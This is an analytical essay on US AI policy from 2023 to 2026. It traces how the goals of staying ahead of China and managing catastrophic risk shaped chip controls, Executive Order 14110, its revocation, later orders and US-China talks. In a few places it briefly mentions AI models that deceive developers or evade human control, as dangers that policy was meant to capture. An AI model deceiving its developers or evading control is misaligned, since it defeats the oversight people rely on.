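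Washington then repeated the sequence of October 2023 more quickly. On 16 November it restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and on 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent's department had written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the official who led the talks on AI risk had also helped tighten the controls. China had threatened countermeasures but still promised more cooperation on AI at the summit, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

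After the meeting, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own. This would go further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding is not in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese account says only that AI should stay under human control and does not mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, or whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

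The temptation to break this promise is also greater than with nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wanted AI so it could make decisions faster than its enemies. He feared that without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. An officer could approve every recommendation within a second and still be technically involved in the decision.

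Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails.

It is unclear whether the formal exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and preparations were under way. If the September agreement required only a further exchange of views, the technical talks and the Shenzhen meeting arguably satisfied it. By early December the two presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two countries' militaries had met twice in November to discuss crisis communication and unsafe encounters.

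Three days before the scheduled dialogue, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next topic be what developers must do before releasing a system. An agreement on this would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because outsiders can test a released model. American officials already test Chinese models that anyone can download. Beijing would have more trouble checking the leading American models, which their developers do not offer for download or sell in China.

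## Which view shaped policy, and why

By the end of 2023, American policy came closest to the view that the United States should keep its lead over China and manage the risk of catastrophe at the same time. Navigating AI Risks had argued that year that Washington "should do both". The policy does not show that most analysts agreed, and there is much better evidence about what the government did than about what analysts as a group believed.

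### What the analysts thought

The evidence of analysts' opinions comes mostly from essays and testimony, which are a poor substitute for a poll. People write for Foreign Affairs when they have something striking to argue, and senators choose their own witnesses.

Two studies come closest to a survey of this debate, but neither measures it directly. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries. They looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how many others dismissed them, and they left competition between the two countries to future work. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology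 industry. Leach argues that participants used their stories about AI's future to make some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American, but this is better evidence about companies than about defense analysts.

The analysts who published prominent essays or testified, including Matheny, Flournoy, Anderljung and Scharre, and Toner and her co-authors, wanted the United States to stay ahead and AI to be safer. They disagreed about the means, and several wanted licensing, which they did not get. Senators combined the two aims too. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, did not want China to get ahead, but added that "we've got to make sure there's safety and protection". In 2024 Mike Rounds, who had argued against the pause, joined Schumer and two others in asking Senate committees to study how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be.

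### Six decisions

Each of the main decisions fits at least one of the arguments from 2023, but each also has a duller explanation.

| Decision | Argument that best predicted it | Why it might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Slowing down would give China the lead | The government had no clear legal power to order one |
| Voluntary company commitments, July 2023 | Schmidt's case for guidelines written by industry | The companies had already promised or begun much of this |
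| Tighter chip rule, October 2023 | Keeping dangerous technology out of China, and protecting the lead | Officials were repairing a rule from the year before |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The joint view, as analysts at RAND put it | The president did not need a vote in Congress |
| No licensing law | The slowdown argument, stretched to cover regulation | Congress rarely passes laws about technology |
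| Talks with China | Kissinger and Allison's proposal | Officials had spent months preparing the summit |

In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that insiders and outside experts would test new models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies made the same commitments in September, including Palantir, whose technology chief had told the Senate that a pause would only help the adversary. The promise about theft matches Matheny's best reason for a pause, but there was no penalty for breaking it, and nobody outside the companies could easily check whether they kept it.

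The lack of a licensing law is weak evidence that the argument about China persuaded Congress, because Congress rarely passes technology laws. The Daily Herald described the 2024 law ordering the sale or ban of TikTok as one of the only pieces of American technology legislation in decades. Only the executive order is detailed enough to show whose ideas went into it.

### What the order took from the analysts

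President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The order begins with AI's "promise and peril" and argues that rapid progress "compels the United States to lead". Its opening sections do not name China, although one of the eight principles is to promote safety with other nations, "including our competitors".

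The order's central safety measure required companies, under the Defense Production Act, to tell the government about any plans to train a "dual-use foundation model", who owned its weights, how they protected it from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. The order defined such models by the dangers they might pose, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Anderljung and his co-authors had given nearly the same three examples in July. Until officials wrote a better technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

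Senate testimony six weeks earlier had used the same threshold for frontier models, 10²⁶ operations. In that testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed six measures. He spoke only for himself, though he worked at RAND and had served on the National Security Council. In April, his boss, Matheny, had suggested using the Defense Production Act to require such reports.

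| | Matheny, April | Alstott, September | Executive order, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Companies report them | Companies protect the models from theft, and outsiders assess them | Companies report them, their security measures and their test results |
| Computing clusters | Report above 1,000 AI chips | Report above 10,000 advanced chips | Report above 10²⁰ operations a second |
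| Checks on who rents compute | Cloud companies with Pentagon contracts check all customers | Large clusters check anyone doing a very large computation | Commerce proposes rules covering foreign customers |
| Power to hold back a model | Yes, through licensing, which he proposed at the hearing | Yes, until developers fix its safety problems | No |

The order's threshold for clusters was much looser than it looks. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so 10²⁰ operations a second takes

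10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

The order's threshold for reporting a model, 10²⁶ operations, was ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which the order did not require anyone to report, could reach that total in just under four months at full speed. Companies had to report planned training, so the government would still have heard about the model, but it would have relied on the company to recognize that its plans qualified.

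The order's reporting section left out Alstott's boldest proposal, an independent assessment of frontier models before training, during training and before release, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The order required a company to report if it found that its model could help someone make a pathogen, but it gave officials no new power to stop the model's release. Alstott also wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA purchases, but the order addressed this only through conditions on federally funded research, which did not apply to private buyers.

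Triolo and Perera (2023), writing for a consultancy in *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI*, called the order sweeping but short of concrete measures. This seems right for catastrophic risk. The joint view prevailed, but in a limited form, because the order gave Washington more information about dangerous models without any power over them. The joint view also shaped only part of the order. Much of the rest concerned workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, which the defense analysts had mostly left to others.

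### People and funders

Critics say the order resembled the analysts' proposals because the analysts helped write it. Senator Ted Cruz made this case in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He cited Politico's reporting that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section with the reporting duty. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, while a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

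The two sides agree that RAND contributed, and the matching threshold makes it unlikely that the contribution was small. But Cruz exaggerated when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. It addressed most of the subjects but left out the strongest remedies. He also wrote that officials could monitor every company even considering an AI model, but the duty applied only to very large models and some biological ones.

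The connections go back to the start of the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records the magazine obtained to show that Matheny, then at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic has lobbied to keep the chip controls. When the White House was preparing the order, Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic.

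Open Philanthropy's money reached other offices too. Fortune (2023), summarizing another Politico report, said the foundation paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the new AI policy groups in the capital had ties to effective altruism, a movement that ranks an AI catastrophe among the most important problems to prevent. In the month of the order, Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a new center for China studies among the uses he chose. The gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, but it shows that money from a funder worried about catastrophe also went to research on China.

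Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior staff. Georgetown paid his salary while he worked at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university, so Open Philanthropy was not paying him. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same reason for a later grant to RAND, saying that Matheny's earlier work had impressed it.

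The defense is sound but incomplete. Matheny was studying risks to human survival long before he advised a president, and nobody has shown that a donor told him what to write. But a foundation can change policy without changing anyone's mind, because it can pay for some experts to be in Washington and not others. In September 2023, the witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on threats from new technology were Alstott, Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of CSIS (U.S. Senate, 2023). Two of the three worked for institutions that Open Philanthropy funded.

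China hawks had networks too. According to the Daily Herald, Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, built a supper club into one of the technology industry's most powerful lobbies, with money from Peter Thiel's venture firm. The group helped draft the TikTok law. Anyone who distrusts the safety analysts because of their funding has to be just as suspicious of the hawks.

### How talk of a race spread

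The idea that America was in an AI race predates the 2023 debate, and companies were quick to use it. Transformer traces it to 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build general AI, and one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. By 2024 a website funded by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

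In its 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same framing in other AI companies' submissions. It argues that this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival.

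Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, goes further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He helped write the study behind Transformer's account, so the two are not independent. His claim also covers only that race, not all AI competition with China. Beijing's 2017 plan gave Matheny a fair reason to worry, but there is much less evidence that China was racing for superintelligence, which its main blueprint for using AI in its economy does not mention.

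This shows that companies used the argument, but its effect on anyone is harder to establish. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large Pentagon contracts, but they also sold things the Pentagon wanted. Companies also disagreed about what the race required. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and Anthropic wanted to stop those sales. Tarun Chhabra, who went from Biden's White House to Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the company emphasized export controls because "hardware is our advantage for the next several years".

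### What would tell the explanations apart

There are at least five possible explanations for why the joint view shaped policy in 2023, and several could be true together. It may have done so because it required no powerful group to give up much, because the chip controls already existed, because its supporters had government jobs and generous funders, because companies gained from talk of a race, or because the evidence favored it.

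The light burden on companies best explains the form the policy took. Companies had to report tests that many of them were already running, for models they had not yet built. California's 2024 bill would have imposed real duties, but the industry fought it and the governor vetoed it. Nvidia does not fit this explanation well, because it lost sales to the chip rules and could not stop them under Biden. Pointing to the power of security officials does not account for Nvidia's losses if the only evidence of that power is that the officials got their way.

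Competition with China was shaping American policy before the debate of 2023, since Washington imposed the chip controls a month before ChatGPT came out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the host Sebastian Mallaby credited that timing to "quite some foresight." The debate added a second reason for the existing controls and led to a reporting requirement.

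The networks best explain the order's details. Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for years and might have produced an order without RAND, but it is hard to imagine that order setting the same threshold or using the Defense Production Act in the same way. Comparing RAND's drafts with the White House's earlier drafts would show how much came from outside. If officials had written the reporting requirement before RAND's text arrived, the critics' case would be much weaker.

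One way to test whether the evidence shaped policy is to see whether policy changed after people learned more. In 2023 nobody could say when models would become dangerous, so the evidence supported gathering information but not great confidence or great alarm. A reporting duty was a sensible response, so the evidence explains the order about as well as the light burden it imposed does. The two explanations predict different policies only later, when models became more dangerous and rules against them would have been more burdensome.

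Accounts also differ on which half of the joint view officials cared about. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that Biden's senior aides said in private that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Pirate Wires, a publication critical of the administration, argued that safety always came first and that securing the lead came late. The order's length supports Pirate Wires' account, but the chip controls came a year earlier and did more than any other measure to change what companies could do. The aides' remarks are weak evidence of motive, however, because they were made to reporters in the administration's last days, especially since the incoming president wanted to look tough on China.

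### The revocation and the Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. By then, agencies had spent more than a year carrying it out. The White House (2024) claimed that they had completed all of the more than one hundred actions due in the first year, and described the aim as ensuring that America "leads the way in seizing the promise and managing the risks". The revocation did not itself withdraw the guidance agencies had already written, but it removed the basis for the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

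Cruz's letter quotes an April 2024 RAND paper that had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress pass something more permanent. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, had also objected to basing testing and reporting rules on a Cold War law about national defense. A law from Congress would have answered both complaints, so the lack of a licensing law mattered even to people who did not want licensing.

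David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the revocation by pointing to DeepSeek's R1, which came out the same day. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. This is a weak criticism of the reporting duty. R1 took only about a 25th of the compute that triggered the duty, so an American company training a similar model would have had nothing to report. It is more reasonable as a worry about where the order might lead, since a government that collects reports on models may later want to approve them. But R1 did not cause the revocation, which Trump had promised during his campaign, before anyone had seen the model.

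Three days later Trump ordered a new action plan within 180 days and made Sacks one of the officials responsible for it, as Fortune (2025) reported. The AI Action Plan, published in July, opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for fewer regulations, faster data center construction and more government use of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also directs the Federal Trade Commission to review its Biden-era investigations for legal theories that might "unduly burden AI innovation", according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

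The plan still kept more of the 2023 agenda than its opening suggests. It called for federal testers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and for better enforcement of the chip controls. Alstott had proposed versions of the first two. A critic of the race framing might answer that the opening line still did harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

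The competitive half of the policy also changed. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sought American "dominance across many domains" and set out to stop states from regulating AI. The same month he agreed to let Nvidia sell much stronger chips to China. Biden's officials had thought winning meant denying China the hardware, but Sacks thought it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell China the chips.

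Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) made the good point that the case for denial depends heavily on whether superintelligence is close. If it is, a few months' advantage might be decisive, but otherwise giving up the Chinese market costs a lot for little benefit. The commentary also said that progress had plateaued, which looked wrong within months.

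### The return of oversight in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its skill at hacking, and the administration began to reconsider its position on oversight. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it was taking up policies it had once rejected. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that models might have to go through a process before release "just like an FDA drug", in remarks that the campaign group Encode reproduced. His idea was close to what Anderljung and Scharre had proposed in 2023, though the administration had no obvious ties to the old networks.

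Then Trump postponed the order. Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, all spoke with him in the hours before, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead," Trump told reporters. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the postponement to the lobbying and notes that much of Trump's own movement favored regulation.

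Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Companies can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). NOTUS reported that the order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

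Trump's order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it lets officials examine a model themselves, whereas Biden's would have given them the company's own test results. It is weaker in every other respect, because a company can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order would leave gaps if companies declined, and that it continues a shift from AI safety toward AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

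This episode is the best test of the explanations. New evidence put oversight back on the agenda, under officials who had campaigned against it and without help from RAND's allies in the White House. The companies then used the lead over China as an argument to weaken it, and only the part that cost them least survived. So Washington seems to act in response to evidence, but how much it does seems to depend on the cost to industry.

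On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Most of the signatories had also made the July 2023 commitments, which were just as voluntary. The accord's one advantage over them is that an auditor may notice a broken promise, whereas in 2023 the public mostly had to trust the companies.

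### Why the competitive half lasted

The reason is partly legal. The chip controls rest on a statute and an agency with its own enforcement staff, while the reporting duty rested on an executive order that a president could cancel alone. But the law can't fully explain the outcome, since Trump eased the chip rules when he wanted to and would probably have ended the reporting rule even if it had been finalized.

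The goal of staying ahead of China is also vague enough to justify opposite policies, which helps it outlast any one of them. Officials used it to block chip sales and then to approve them, to support the Pentagon's budget and to oppose California's safety tests. Safety proposals are more specific and therefore easier to repeal. For example, a new administration can abolish a requirement that companies report training runs and announce that it has done so.

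The earlier arguments for safety made this worse. Alstott told the Senate that oversight would not hurt American innovation and would "bolster U.S. competitiveness". Toner, Xiao and Ding had said that China was too far behind to exploit American rules. These arguments won over people whose first concern was the lead, but only for as long as they believed that safety rules would not threaten it. Once Sacks claimed that the rules were a burden and DeepSeek seemed close behind, these people had no reason left to defend the order. Anyone who had supported it because an engineered pandemic would be terrible, whatever China did, would still have had a reason to defend it.

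The safety measures that lasted address threats from hostile people. Washington still worries about thieves copying American models, foreign hackers and terrorists ordering DNA. These concerns are easy to reconcile with a rivalry with China, but loss of control is not, because the danger comes from the developer's own system. Biden's order counted a model as dangerous if it might evade human control. Trump's order covers models based only on their cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking even if it deceived its developers or helped someone make a pathogen.
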